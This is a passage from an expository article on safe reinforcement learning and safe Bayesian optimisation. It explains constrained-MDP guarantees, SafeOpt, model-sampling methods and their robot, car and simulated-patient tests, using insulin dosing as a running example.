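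4. It calculates the pessimistic cost of the baseline policy. If this is at or above the midpoint between c₀ and d, it uses the baseline for the next episode.
5. Otherwise, it looks at all policies whose pessimistic cost is at most d and uses the one with the highest optimistic reward.

Suppose the limit is an average of 3 low readings a day and the patient's present settings cause 1. At first the algorithm has so little data that its pessimistic estimate for these settings might be 8. It keeps using the present settings until that estimate drops below 2. By then it can also accept policies that follow the present settings nearly all the time and occasionally give a little more insulin at breakfast. The data from those policies shrink the error margins for larger breakfast doses, so the algorithm can use these doses more often if they turn out to be safe.

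The method needs optimism about rewards as well as pessimism about costs. With pessimism alone, the algorithm would have no reason to leave the baseline. Optimism raises the estimated value of untried actions, so the algorithm tries them as soon as the cost estimates permit. Liu and colleagues make the reward bonus larger when the baseline is close to the cost limit, because the pessimistic estimates can then exclude the best policy for a long time. The larger bonus keeps the algorithm moving toward that policy.

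With probability at least 1 − δ, all the error margins contain the true values at the same time. Every policy chosen in step 5 is then safe, because its true cost is no higher than its pessimistic cost, which is at most d. The baseline is safe by assumption.

Theorists measure the price of learning as *regret*, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy that meets the limit. Over K episodes, Liu and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than

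(H³ ÷ (d − c₀)) × √(S³AK)

leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that hardly depends on K. The average loss per episode therefore falls with the square root of K, and four times as many episodes halve it. Several earlier algorithms had regret of the same order in K, but their total violation of the limit could also grow with √K. The new algorithm removes the violations at the cost of a larger regret, especially when the baseline is close to the limit.

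The theorem applies to expected costs, so a single day can still exceed the limit by chance. It also requires a baseline that is safe for the particular patient, and standard care that is safe on average may not be. The requirement to know the baseline's exact cost is easier to drop. Liu and colleagues show how to do without it, and *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) does so by using a cautious estimate of that cost.

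Li and colleagues also extend the guarantee to tasks with several goals, such as more time in range and fewer interruptions for the patient. One version of their algorithm explores once, without knowing how much each goal matters, and can then compute a safe policy for any weighting of the goals. A patient could therefore change their mind about the trade-off without another period of exploration.

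The algorithm can explore only within the margin between the limit and the baseline's cost. For a person who spends 1% of the day below 70 mg/dL, a 4% limit leaves a margin of about 8.6 five-minute readings a day. For a person already at 4%, the margin is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. The method therefore has no margin to explore for the people with the most frequent lows, who may have the most to gain from a better policy.

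### Finding a baseline with more room

A baseline may be close to the limit even though much safer policies exist. The *safety margin* ζ, which the papers call the Slater constant, is how far inside the limit the safest available policy stays. The baseline's own margin, m, is at most ζ. In the result of Liu and colleagues, the main part of the regret is proportional to √K ÷ m, so it is large when the baseline is close to the limit.

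Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, reduce the regret to √K ÷ ζ by first searching for a better baseline policy. The algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of the largest margin any policy could have and a pessimistic estimate of the margin of the policy it is trying. When the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, the search stops and that policy becomes the baseline for the rest of learning. The search adds regret proportional to 1 ÷ (mζ), which does not grow with the number of episodes.

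When the algorithm selects a policy during the search that it cannot yet show to be safe, it chooses at random between that policy and the baseline. If the limit is 3 low readings, the baseline causes 1 and the new policy could cause as many as 11, it uses the baseline with probability 0.8, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. Zuo and Stradi count this as zero violation because the expected number of low readings, averaged over the random choice, stays at the limit. But on one day in five the patient follows a policy that might cause 11 low readings, and few doctors would call that day safe. The guarantee is acceptable for harms that add up, such as mild lows. It is much weaker than "zero violation" suggests for harms where one bad day is enough.

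Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm with the same guarantee can avoid losses from this search. Their proof uses pairs of cases with the same baseline, much like the two patients above. Suppose the limit on some side effect is 20% and the baseline causes it in 19% of episodes. Two other treatments, X and Y, work better than the baseline. For one type of patient, X has a side-effect rate of 10% and Y breaks the limit. For the other type, Y has the 10% rate and X breaks the limit.

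An algorithm that has to be safe for both types can use X or Y in only roughly m ÷ ζ of episodes, here 0.01 ÷ 0.10, or one in ten. Each use gives only a little evidence about the patient's type, in proportion to ζ², so telling the types apart takes on the order of 1 ÷ 0.10² = 100 uses. At one use per ten episodes, that means about 1,000 episodes, leaving out constant factors. A baseline with a rate of 18% would halve this number. A more cautious starting treatment therefore shortens the search, but in diabetes a baseline with fewer lows usually has higher glucose.

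### When no safe policy is known

Liu and colleagues also consider an algorithm that is given the expected cost c₀ of some policy but not the policy itself. As the example of the two patients shows, this algorithm cannot guarantee a safe first episode. They prove instead that its total violation stays under a fixed amount, no matter how many episodes it runs.

The algorithm uses an adjustable penalty on safety costs and aims for a limit stricter than the real one. The extra strictness is large at first and shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes. The algorithm's errors in estimating costs shrink at about the same rate, so the extra strictness eventually makes up for them.

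A fixed amount can still be very large. In the proof, it grows with the fifth power of the number of decisions per episode and the third power of the number of states, and the violations come mainly in the early episodes. If the algorithm treats patients one after another, the first patients bear nearly all the harm. Li and colleagues prove a similar result with a separate estimation phase, in which the algorithm finds a safe policy before it starts improving the treatment. That arrangement seems easier to supervise in medicine, because staff would know which patients were at most risk and could watch them more closely.

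Another problem is that Liu and colleagues' "total violation" adds up the amounts by which each episode's expected cost is above or below the limit, so a very safe episode can cancel an unsafe one. Suppose the limit is 3 low readings a day and an algorithm alternates between a policy that causes 6 and one that causes none. Over 100 days the total violation is zero, but 50 of the days are unsafe.

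Müller and colleagues show that this can happen in practice. In algorithms that adjust a penalty, the penalty often rises after some unsafe episodes until the policy is too cautious, then falls until the policy is unsafe again. The average over all episodes settles down even though the policies keep swinging. In simulations with five states, five actions and five decisions per episode, a standard algorithm of this type kept breaking the limit for as long as it ran. Many methods that use neural networks adjust a penalty in the same way.

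Müller and colleagues therefore count only the amounts above the limit, so the alternating algorithm would have a total violation of 150 readings after 100 days. This stricter total also limits the number of unsafe episodes. Each day that exceeds the limit by 3 readings or more adds at least 3 to the total, so a total of 150 allows at most 50 such days.

Their own algorithm damps the swings by rewarding some randomness in the policy and by pulling the penalty toward zero. They prove that its strict total grows no faster than K to the power 0.93. The share of clearly unsafe episodes therefore goes to zero, but the bound guarantees that it halves only after about 20,000 times as many episodes. They report better behaviour in simulation than the bound suggests. Algorithms that need more computation, because they solve a full planning problem before each episode, have a strict total that grows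 only with √K, so four times as many episodes are enough to halve the share.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2020), in *Performance and safety of Bayesian model predictive control*, count unsafe episodes more directly. Model predictive control, which is widely used in industry, uses a model to predict the effect of a sequence of actions, carries out the first one, then measures the result and plans again. At the start of each episode, their algorithm draws one model at random from those that fit the data so far and plans with it. When there is little data, these models differ widely and the algorithm explores a lot, but as data accumulates they become similar and it explores less.

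Two changes make the method cautious. The controller plans to stay some distance inside the limit, and it subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever it comes closer than that. If the penalty is large enough, every unsafe episode adds at least some fixed amount of regret, which we can call g. This gives

number of unsafe episodes ≤ total regret ÷ g

rounded up to a whole number. For systems whose state changes in proportion to the state and the control, with a suitable reward, they prove that regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. A bound of 20 unsafe episodes in the first 100 would then become a bound of 200 in the first 10,000, and the share would fall from 20% to 2%. Designers cannot make the bound as small as they like by raising the penalty, because the penalty is part of the reward and makes the regret larger too.

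The guarantee holds only if a controller with the correct model can stay inside the stricter limit. The bound is an average over the algorithm's initial probability distribution over possible systems. If that distribution describes typical adults with diabetes, the bound holds for such adults on average, but a person with unusual insulin needs could have many more unsafe days. As in the other results, an "unsafe" episode is one that breaks the limit in expectation.

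Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the method on a simulated drone that had to stay within a set range and above a minimum height. In 100 experiments, it broke the limits more in the early episodes, because it explored, than a controller that always planned with its current best estimate. It controlled the drone better later, and its total regret levelled off while the other controller's kept growing.

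### How many episodes learning can take

The results above describe how violations and regret grow. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, by Liu, Li and Yang (2026), gives the number of episodes needed to find a good policy. The authors consider two goals, both of which allow the final policy to earn up to ε less reward than the best allowed policy. If the final policy may also exceed the limit by up to ε, the number of episodes is about

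SAH³ ÷ ε²

and if the final policy must not exceed the limit at all, it is about

SAH⁵ ÷ (ε²ζ²)

Both formulas leave out constant factors and logarithms.

In the paper, the reward and cost of each decision range from 0 to 1, so neither can total more than H in an episode. A small task might have 10 states, 5 actions and 24 decisions per episode, one for each hour of the day. If ε and ζ are both 2.4, a tenth of the maximum, the first formula gives 50 × 13,824 ÷ 5.76 = 120,000 episodes. The second gives 50 × 7,962,624 ÷ 33.2, or about 12 million. At one episode per day, these would take about 330 years and 33,000 years.

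The calculation is simpler if ε and ζ are shares of the maximum. The task has 10 × 5 × 24 = 1,200 combinations of state, action and hour. Dividing 1,200 by 0.1² gives 120,000, and dividing by 0.1² again gives 12 million. The result depends heavily on the number of decisions per day, as the table shows for the same 10 states, 5 actions and 10% shares.

| Decisions per day | Combinations to learn | Episodes if small violations are allowed | Episodes if the final policy must have none |
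|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (one per meal) | 150 | 15,000 | 1.5 million |
| 24 (hourly) | 1,200 | 120,000 | 12 million |
| 288 (every five minutes) | 14,400 | 1.44 million | 144 million |

The second goal takes 100 times as many episodes because the algorithm has to aim below the limit to be sure of ending under it. It can lower its expected cost by an amount x by following the safest policy some of the time, but that policy may earn very little reward, so the algorithm may lose up to xH ÷ ζ in reward. To keep this loss under ε, x can be at most ζε ÷ H, which here is 0.24. The algorithm therefore has to measure costs about ten times more precisely than when an error of 2.4 was acceptable, which takes 100 times the data.

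"No violation" applies only to the final policy, which is a mixture of all the policies from training, with one picked at random for each new episode. The mixture meets the limit on average, but some of its policies may not. Violations during training can also cancel out. Liu, Li and Yang's result is therefore much weaker than a count of unharmed patients.

For the hardest tasks of a given size, no algorithm can do much better than these formulas. When small violations are allowed, the formula matches the known minimum for tasks with no safety limit, so the limit adds almost no difficulty. When the final policy must have no violations, the formula matches the minimum for an algorithm that can start from any state, as in a simulator. In the worst case, then, a simulator saves little data, but failures in it harm nobody.

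The result for learning without any violation is even less practical. For the same small task with a baseline margin of 2.4, the algorithm in Liu, Zhou and colleagues' proof could use up to about 690 million episodes just running the baseline, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

These figures do not predict how long a medical task would take, because they apply to tasks in which data on one combination reveal nothing about any other. The algorithm has to learn the effect of 5 units at 3 p.m. separately from the effect of 5 units at 4 p.m., and neither helps it guess the effect of 6 units. In the 120,000-episode case, it sees each combination 2,400 times on average. Insulin's effects are more regular. A larger dose lowers glucose more, neighbouring hours are similar, and a few numbers, such as insulin sensitivity, describe much of the difference between people. The continual reassessment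 method needs few patients because it too relies on regularities like these.

The figures could also be too low. Ten states are far too few to describe a patient's recent glucose and insulin, and the hidden constants may be large. The theorems also assume that the rules linking actions to results stay the same across episodes, but insulin needs change with illness, exercise and season. The formulas are most useful for comparisons. For example, halving ε takes four times as many episodes, as does halving the safety margin if the final policy must have no violations.

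*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for an algorithm when states do share structure. The guarantees hold if a fixed number n of features describes each situation and rewards, costs and next states depend linearly on those features. Given a safe baseline policy, the algorithm keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode, and its regret still grows with √K. Neither the regret nor the computing time depends on the number of states, so dividing glucose into finer levels does not increase them.

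The algorithm also returns to the baseline only while it is unsure that the baseline itself is safe. In a simpler version of the problem, with one decision per episode, the number of episodes that use the baseline provably grows only logarithmically with K.

However, the new bound rises steeply with the number of decisions H and the number of features n, in proportion to H⁴ and n^2.5. Kitamura and colleagues list an earlier bound for separate states that is proportional to S√A H^2.5, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With five features, five actions and 24 decisions, and ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller only when there are more than about 2,900 states. An insulin task could easily have that many, since 40 glucose levels, 20 levels of insulin on board and 10 levels of recent carbohydrate make 8,000. A bigger concern is that the linear assumption may not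 be accurate enough. If it is wrong for some patient, the proof no longer applies to that patient, and the algorithm may be unable to detect the error.

### Errors that no later episode can repair

All the theorems so far assume that each episode starts afresh, whatever happened in the one before. This assumption does not hold after a death or a brain injury. The theorems also add up costs between 0 and 1, and in such a total a fatal event could count for no more than a few bad readings.

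Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study learning in which a single mistake can be irreparable. At each step, their algorithm sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, such as a supervising doctor, what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The algorithm tries to keep the product of the chosen actions' probabilities high, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step. It never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

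The algorithm knows in advance that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk at most proportional to the difference between the two situations. But Plaut and colleagues prove that this knowledge is not enough in general. If the algorithm asks for help in a shrinking share of steps, there are cases in which the mentor would never cause a catastrophe but the algorithm, given enough time, is almost certain to cause one.

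The proof builds such a case from many small risks. Suppose one measurement between 0 and 1 describes the patient, and divide this range into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries a small risk, at most 1 in 20,000 and about 1 in 40,000 on average. Knowing the right action in one section doesn't help identify the right action in the next. Suppose also that the algorithm makes a million decisions and asks for help 1,000 times.

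At least 9,000 sections never receive an answer, so the algorithm can only guess in them. About half of these guesses are wrong, which makes roughly 450,000 wrong decisions. At an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each, the expected number of catastrophes would be about 11 if catastrophes could repeat, and the chance of avoiding all of them is less than 1 in 50,000. The problem would be hard to detect because no single decision looked dangerous, and by the rule of three, a few thousand decisions without a catastrophe cannot rule out a risk of 1 in 40,000.

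Stronger guarantees are possible if the mentor follows a rule simple enough to learn. For example, the mentor might treat whenever a reading is above a threshold that the algorithm does not know. The algorithm can then estimate the threshold closely from a modest number of the mentor's answers, provided that patients' readings are spread out and not chosen to trick it. Plaut and colleagues prove that for rules of this kind, and for more complicated ones that still have limited flexibility, an algorithm can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking for help in a smaller and smaller share of steps. Their algorithm keeps a list of candidate rules and gives less weight to those that disagree with the mentor. It asks occasionally at random, and it always asks when the current situation is unlike any in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take.

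The share of decisions that prompt a question may fall very slowly. With two measurements describing each patient, the proof bounds the number of questions by roughly the number of decisions to the power 0.9. Under that bound, halving the share takes about 1,000 times as many decisions. With five measurements, it takes about 4 million times as many. As with the episode counts, the results could be far better in a real task with more structure, but the bound gives no reason to expect that a doctor could soon stop supervising.

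The algorithm is also only as safe as its mentor, since the proof compares the two. Because it learns to copy the mentor, it cannot discover a better treatment. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could earn more reward and ask fewer questions when some actions are irreversible and there is only one attempt. An algorithm that learned while treating a patient with sepsis would face both conditions.

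## Benchmark and robot tests of models that predict safe actions

An algorithm can learn in far fewer episodes than the theorems suggest if it assumes that similar doses have similar effects. This assumption lets it build a model that predicts the effects of untried doses and estimates how wrong each prediction might be. The algorithm tries a dose only if the dose would be safe even when the prediction is off by a plausible amount. Researchers have tested this approach mainly on simulated tasks and robots, where a failure can at worst break a machine.

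### Predicting the effect of an untried dose

The simplest case is a controller with one or two adjustable settings, such as the carbohydrate ratio in an insulin pump. The algorithm picks values for the settings, runs one episode with them, and receives two noisy scores, one for performance and one for safety. *Bayesian optimisation* is a way to find the best values in few episodes by fitting a model to the results so far and using it to choose which values to try next.

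The model is usually a *Gaussian process*, which treats the unknown scores at all possible doses as random quantities that vary together. Before the first trial, the designer chooses a *kernel*, a formula k(a, a′) for how strongly the scores at doses a and a′ are related. After some trials, the predicted score μ at any dose a, and the variance σ² of that prediction, are

μ(a) = **k**ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹**y**  and  σ²(a) = k(a, a) − **k**ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹**k**

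Here **y** lists the measured scores, **k** lists the kernel values between a and each tried dose, K holds the kernel values between all pairs of tried doses, s² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. After a single trial at dose a₁, the matrices are single numbers, and the formulas reduce to

μ(a) = k(a, a₁) × y ÷ (k(a₁, a₁) + s²)  and  σ²(a) = k(a, a) − k(a, a₁)² ÷ (k(a₁, a₁) + s²)

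Suppose the score measures safety, higher is safer, and anything under 0.3 is unacceptable. The kernel is 0.8 to the power d² for doses d units apart, and the noise variance is 0.04. One trial of 6 units gives a score of 1.24. The lower and upper confidence bounds are μ − βσ and μ + βσ, where the multiplier β sets how cautious they are. With β = 2, the model gives:

| Dose | Kernel value | Predicted score | σ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
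|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units (tried) | 1 | 1.19 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.58 |
| 7 units | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.62 | −0.29 | 2.19 |
| 9 units | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.99 | −1.82 | 2.14 |

The trial makes the model's prediction fairly certain for 6 units, less certain for 7 and very uncertain for 9. For doses far from any trial, the prediction returns to its default of zero, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the algorithm treats those doses as unsafe.

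### How SafeOpt chooses the next trial

Sui and colleagues proposed SafeOpt, the best-known safe version of Bayesian optimisation, in 2015. Besides the confidence bounds, it uses a limit on how fast the safety score can change with the dose. If a is a dose already in the safe set, l(a) is its lower bound, L is the steepest possible slope and h is the threshold, SafeOpt adds a new dose a′ to the safe set when

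l(a) − L × |a − a′| ≥ h

In the example, the lower bound at 6 units is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3. If the score can change by at most 0.5 per unit, it stays at or above the threshold for doses within (0.8 − 0.3) ÷ 0.5 = 1 unit. One trial is therefore enough to certify every dose from 5 to 7 units. Without the slope limit, the Gaussian process would certify only doses within about 0.56 units.

SafeOpt then looks for two kinds of dose within the safe set. An *expander* might enlarge the set. If it scored as high as its upper bound, the slope limit would imply that at least one new dose is safe. A *maximiser* might be the best dose, because its upper bound on performance is at least as high as every safe dose's lower bound. SafeOpt tries the expander or maximiser with the widest gap between its bounds.

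The widest gaps are usually at the edge of the safe set, so the early trials mostly enlarge it. In the example, 7 units is an expander with a wide gap, and SafeOpt could try it next. If that trial raises the lower bound there to 0.6, the safe set extends by 0.6 units, to 7.6. If a trial at 7.6 then gives a lower bound of 0.35, the set extends by only another 0.1 units. The steps shrink as the score approaches the threshold. Once trials at the edge can no longer show that a new dose is safe, SafeOpt uses the remaining trials to find the best dose inside the set.

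Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, extended SafeOpt to several safety scores that are separate from performance. They proved that, with a probability the designer chooses, every trial is safe and the algorithm finds a nearly optimal setting after a finite number of trials, which grows with the number of settings it can safely reach.

"Optimal" here means the best setting reachable through safe ones. If doses of 8 to 10 units were unsafe and 11 units were excellent, SafeOpt would never reach 11. Such a gap is unlikely for a single insulin dose, since the risk of low blood sugar rises steadily with the dose. The guarantee applies to a setting's underlying score, without noise, so a safe setting can still give a bad result on some days, as in the theorems about expected cost.

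### Tests on a flying robot

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a small four-rotor drone that had to move one metre sideways. The algorithm tuned two numbers that determine how strongly the drone corrects its position and speed. The allowed range deliberately included values that would certainly cause a crash. Each trial lasted five seconds, and the first used settings that were stable but performed poorly. In 30 trials, the algorithm found much better settings and never tried any that performed below the minimum level set for safety.

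A second experiment used a different controller and scored performance by how closely the drone followed its target position. The researchers again defined safety as a minimum level of performance. The algorithm chose increasingly aggressive settings, which amplified measurement noise, and the drone had a serious crash. Performance had kept improving until it dropped abruptly, which violated the assumption that nearby settings have similar scores.

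The researchers then added a second safety score based on how fast the drone rotated, since a drone wobbles before it becomes unstable. With a limit of 0.5 radians per second, the algorithm stopped expanding before it broke either limit. Similarly, in medicine, whether a patient needed help with severely low blood sugar is a poor safety score because the answer can change from no to yes with little warning. The lowest glucose reading of the day is better because it falls gradually as the dose increases.

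In a further test, the drone flew in a circle, and the algorithm applied what it had learned at 1 metre per second to higher speeds. It treated speed as a *context*, a condition that affects the result but that it does not tune. It raised the speed only when it already had settings it could certify as safe, and reached 1.8 metres per second. For an insulin controller, illness or time of day could be a context. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest that an algorithm with no certified setting for a new context should stop and request help from an expert, which would suit a clinic.

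All these tests tuned two settings. SafeOpt has to check a grid of candidates, and with 50 values per setting, the grid has 2,500 combinations for two settings and about 16 billion for six.

### When the assumed smoothness is wrong

The theorem holds only if β is large enough. The usual formula for β adds a noise term to B, a bound on the true score's *norm*, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply than expected under the kernel. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of had replaced this formula with a fixed number, usually 2, 3 or 4. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 on the drone.

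To measure the effect, Fiedler and colleagues generated an artificial score function and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times for each of three choices of β.

| How SafeOpt set β | Runs with at least one unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 of 10,000 |
| Formula, with the correct norm | 0 of 10,000 |
| Formula, with a norm of 2.5, which was too low | 1,338 of 10,000 |

The designers allowed a 1% chance of any unsafe trial in runs that used the formula, but more than 13% of runs with the wrong norm had an unsafe trial.

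Being cautious enough to be safe can take many more trials. If the norm is 10, as in the functions Fiedler and colleagues generated, β has to be more than 10. In the dose example, one trial of 6 units was enough for a lower bound of 0.8 with β = 2, but with β = 10 it would take about 21 trials at the same dose with the same average score. If B is far too high, the bounds become so wide that the algorithm cannot certify any dose beyond those it started with.

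In practice, nobody knows the norm in advance. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical descriptions of it and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a numerical bound. A doctor could estimate how much one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose, but not the norm of the patient's response.

They therefore proposed an algorithm that uses the Gaussian process only to decide which safe dose to try, and certifies doses without it. A new dose counts as safe if

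measured score − largest possible noise − L × distance ≥ h

If the slope and noise limits are correct, this rule never permits an unsafe trial, whatever the kernel or β. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest getting the slope limit from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Estimating it by experiment is circular, because the experiments must also be safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that slope limits are about as hard to estimate as norms. It instead estimates the norm from data during the search and proves a safety guarantee for this algorithm.

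In medicine, a slope limit has to cover the most sensitive patient, which makes the allowed dose increases smaller for everyone. For example, a person's lowest glucose after a usual meal might be 110 mg/dL, and it must not go below 70. If one extra unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 50 and other factors lower it by at most 20, the next dose can be larger by (110 − 20 − 70) ÷ 50 = 0.4 units. If the limit has to cover people in whom one unit lowers glucose by 100, the increase is 0.2 units for everyone. If an unplanned walk or a smaller meal can lower glucose by 40, no increase is allowed. Insulin needs varied so much from night to night in the people Castagna and colleagues followed that the limit on these other factors, the noise limit, may be the bigger obstacle.

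### Safe under every plausible model

SafeOpt learns from one score per episode and ignores what happened along the way. A day of insulin dosing also produces 288 glucose readings, and each one shows how the body responded to recent doses. A *dynamics model* uses this information by predicting the next state from the present state and action:

next state = f(state, action) + noise

Once the algorithm has a model of f, it can simulate a whole day under any policy before trying the policy on the real system. But a small error at each step can grow into a large one by the end of the day, so using only the best estimate of f is risky. A more cautious approach is to keep every model consistent with the data and accept a policy only if it is safe under all of them.

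Suppose a person's glucose is 160 mg/dL, it must stay at 70 or above, and the data fit three models, in which one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 30, 45 or 60. A dose of 2 units would bring glucose to 100, 70 or 40, so the algorithm rejects it. A dose of 1 unit would bring it to 130, 115 or 100, which is safe in all three models. If glucose then falls to about 115, that result matches the second model and rules out the third, so the algorithm can accept a 2-unit dose the next time glucose is 160. Like SafeOpt, the algorithm uses the results of safe doses to decide whether larger ones are safe.

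A cautious algorithm also needs some optimism, as in the algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, or it may never choose a dose that tells the models apart. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), the plan must be safe under every plausible model and end back in a region known to be safe, but only one plausible model has to predict that the plan will reach an informative state.

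### Replacing all plausible models with a sample

Checking a policy against every plausible model is usually impossible, because there are infinitely many. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026 by a team at ETH Zurich, checks it against a random sample. The method, SBSRL, describes the system with a Gaussian process and works as follows:

1. It draws a number of possible models at random before learning starts.
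2. Before each episode, it trims the drawn models so that they stay within the confidence bounds that the data now allow.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose expected cost is below a slightly stricter limit in every drawn model.
4. It also requires the policy to pass through states where the model is uncertain, so that the total uncertainty along the way is at least a set amount.
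5. It runs the policy for one episode, adds the data and repeats. When no safe policy is uncertain enough to satisfy step 4, it stops exploring and uses the best safe policy.

Earlier methods commonly added a reward bonus for visiting uncertain states, but the size of the bonus was hard to choose. SBSRL gives up reward for information only when the policy that looks best is not informative enough to meet the requirement in step 4. On a simulated pendulum, it found a good policy in fewer episodes than ActSafe, an earlier method that only explored for its first three or five episodes.

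The team proved that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, learning ends after a finite number of episodes, and the final policy is close to the best one that can be reached through safe policies. The proof assumes that the designer knows how wrong the initial model can be and has at least one policy that is safe, with some room to spare, under every initially plausible model. The second assumption is stricter than the one in the results of Liu, Zhou and colleagues, where the baseline policy only has to be safe in the real system.

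The proof works because, with enough draws, at least one model is very close to the truth, and the stricter limit covers the remaining difference. The number of draws needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. If a random draw has a 5% chance of being close enough for one variable, such as glucose, 59 draws give a 95% chance that at least one is close enough. With four such variables drawn independently, the chance per draw falls to about 6 in a million, and a 95% chance of success takes about 480,000 draws. The allowed error also shrinks with the square of the number of decisions, so it is 144 times smaller for a day with 288 decisions than for a day with 24.

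The tests with Gaussian processes used 30 sampled models, far fewer than the proof would normally require, so the evidence for safety in these tests is the recorded violations. In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart, SBSRL stayed within the limits in every episode across five runs. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. One way of sampling the models caused small violations on the cart task, averaging about 0.03 in the worst evaluation run, against a limit of 1.5.

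Gaussian processes are slow with large datasets, so for harder tasks the team replaced them with five neural networks trained on the same data. The model is uncertain where the networks disagree. The proofs do not cover this version. The team tested it on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task, and it stayed within the safety limits in all of them. Each run started from a policy trained on previously recorded data.

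### A real car with 75 training episodes

The ETH team also ran the neural-network version on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a row of tyres. The controller made 60 decisions per second. The team first recorded 25,000 steps of driving with a safe but mediocre policy and trained the networks on them. The car then learned for 75 episodes, and the team repeated the experiment three times.

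SBSRL improved on the starting policy and kept the cost, defined as the energy lost in collisions, within the limit throughout learning. A version that used only the average of the five networks had higher costs. The limit allowed light contact with the tyres, so the result does not show that the car never hit anything.

A medical study could run 75 episodes, but the method also needs the recorded driving. Its 25,000 steps take about seven minutes at 60 steps per second, but would take 87 days at one glucose reading every five minutes. Many people with diabetes already have that much sensor data, so this requirement could be easier to meet than it looks, provided the data include enough variety in doses.

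The tests had too few runs to show that failures are rare. At 95% confidence, three successful runs cannot rule out a 63% chance that a run breaks the limit, and the 25 successful runs on each simulated task cannot rule out an 11% chance. Someone also had to put the car back at the start after each episode. The team names this need for resets as a limitation, and a patient cannot be returned to a starting state in the same way.

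### Choosing the time of the next decision

All the methods so far make decisions at fixed intervals. In a hospital, staff also choose when to check a patient again, and the patient can get worse between checks. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses both the treatment and the time of the next decision. The method is limited to a fixed number of decisions, with a minimum and maximum gap between them. It must stay within the safety limit with a set probability at all times, including between checks.

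The program receives patient data only at the checks, so Wang and colleagues use a margin that grows with the time between checks. At each check, the current value plus the largest plausible change before the next check must be within the limit.

Suppose the limit for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen, is 8.5 mmol/L. If lactate can rise by up to 1 mmol/L an hour under the chosen treatment, plus a total of 0.5 from unpredictable causes, a patient at 5 could wait up to (8.5 − 0.5 − 5) ÷ 1 = 3 hours until the next check, but a patient at 7 could wait only one hour. In the full formula, the possible change grows exponentially with time, so long gaps between checks need much larger margins. The theorem also divides the allowed risk among the decisions. If the chance of any violation may be 5% and there are eight decisions, each gap must be safe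 with a probability of about 99.4%.

The program learns from records of past treatment and gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would do. The theory makes the strong assumption that these records cover every treatment and every gap between checks that the policy might choose. If staff checked every patient every four hours, the records contain no eight-hour gaps. The method also assumes that the patient's state is fully known at each check and that all treatments change at the same time.

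The records usually show the patient's state only at the two ends of a gap, so the practical version estimates the largest change in between from the difference between those two values. If lactate went from 6 to 9 and back to 6 between two blood tests, the records would show no change and the estimate would miss the rise. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues simplified further by using one constant margin.

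The method was tested on a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator was a neural network fitted to the hospital records of one representative patient. The method was combined with four standard learning algorithms. CPO and PCPO respect a safety limit, while SAC and TRPO only maximise reward. Each policy treated the simulated patient 500 times, making eight decisions per run. A run counted as safe if lactate stayed under 8.5 after a critical time of 20 hours.

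| Learning algorithm | Respects a safety limit? | Safe runs, policy chose the times | Safe runs, equal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Yes | 100% | 0.6% |
| PCPO | Yes | 99.6% | 4.6% |
| SAC | No | 25.8% | 0% |
| TRPO | No | 3.2% | 0.2% |

Letting policies choose their own times made a large difference, but only together with a safety limit. The baseline was also weak, since policies with equal intervals nearly always failed, even with a limit. The limit was lax. Lactate averaged 6.2 mmol/L in the runs that were 100% safe, although Wang and colleagues note that doctors regard levels above 2 as abnormal and link levels above 4 to much higher mortality. With CPO and PCPO, policies that chose their own times also had slightly better organ failure scores than those with equal intervals. The CPO scores were 7.85 against 8.15 (lower is better), a difference that may not matter to a patient.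 With SAC and TRPO, the policies that chose their own times had worse scores.

Wang and colleagues say their safety analysis covers only the finished policy. The method would not protect patients during exploration, but its margin for the time between checks could be added to methods that limit exploration.

### From repeated runs to patients

In a simulated benchmark, researchers know the true safety score of every setting, so they can count every failure, which is impossible in a clinical study. They can also repeat a run thousands of times. Fiedler and colleagues could therefore measure a failure rate of 29% to within about one percentage point and show that it fell to zero when they changed only β. The same comparison on patients would be slow and unethical.

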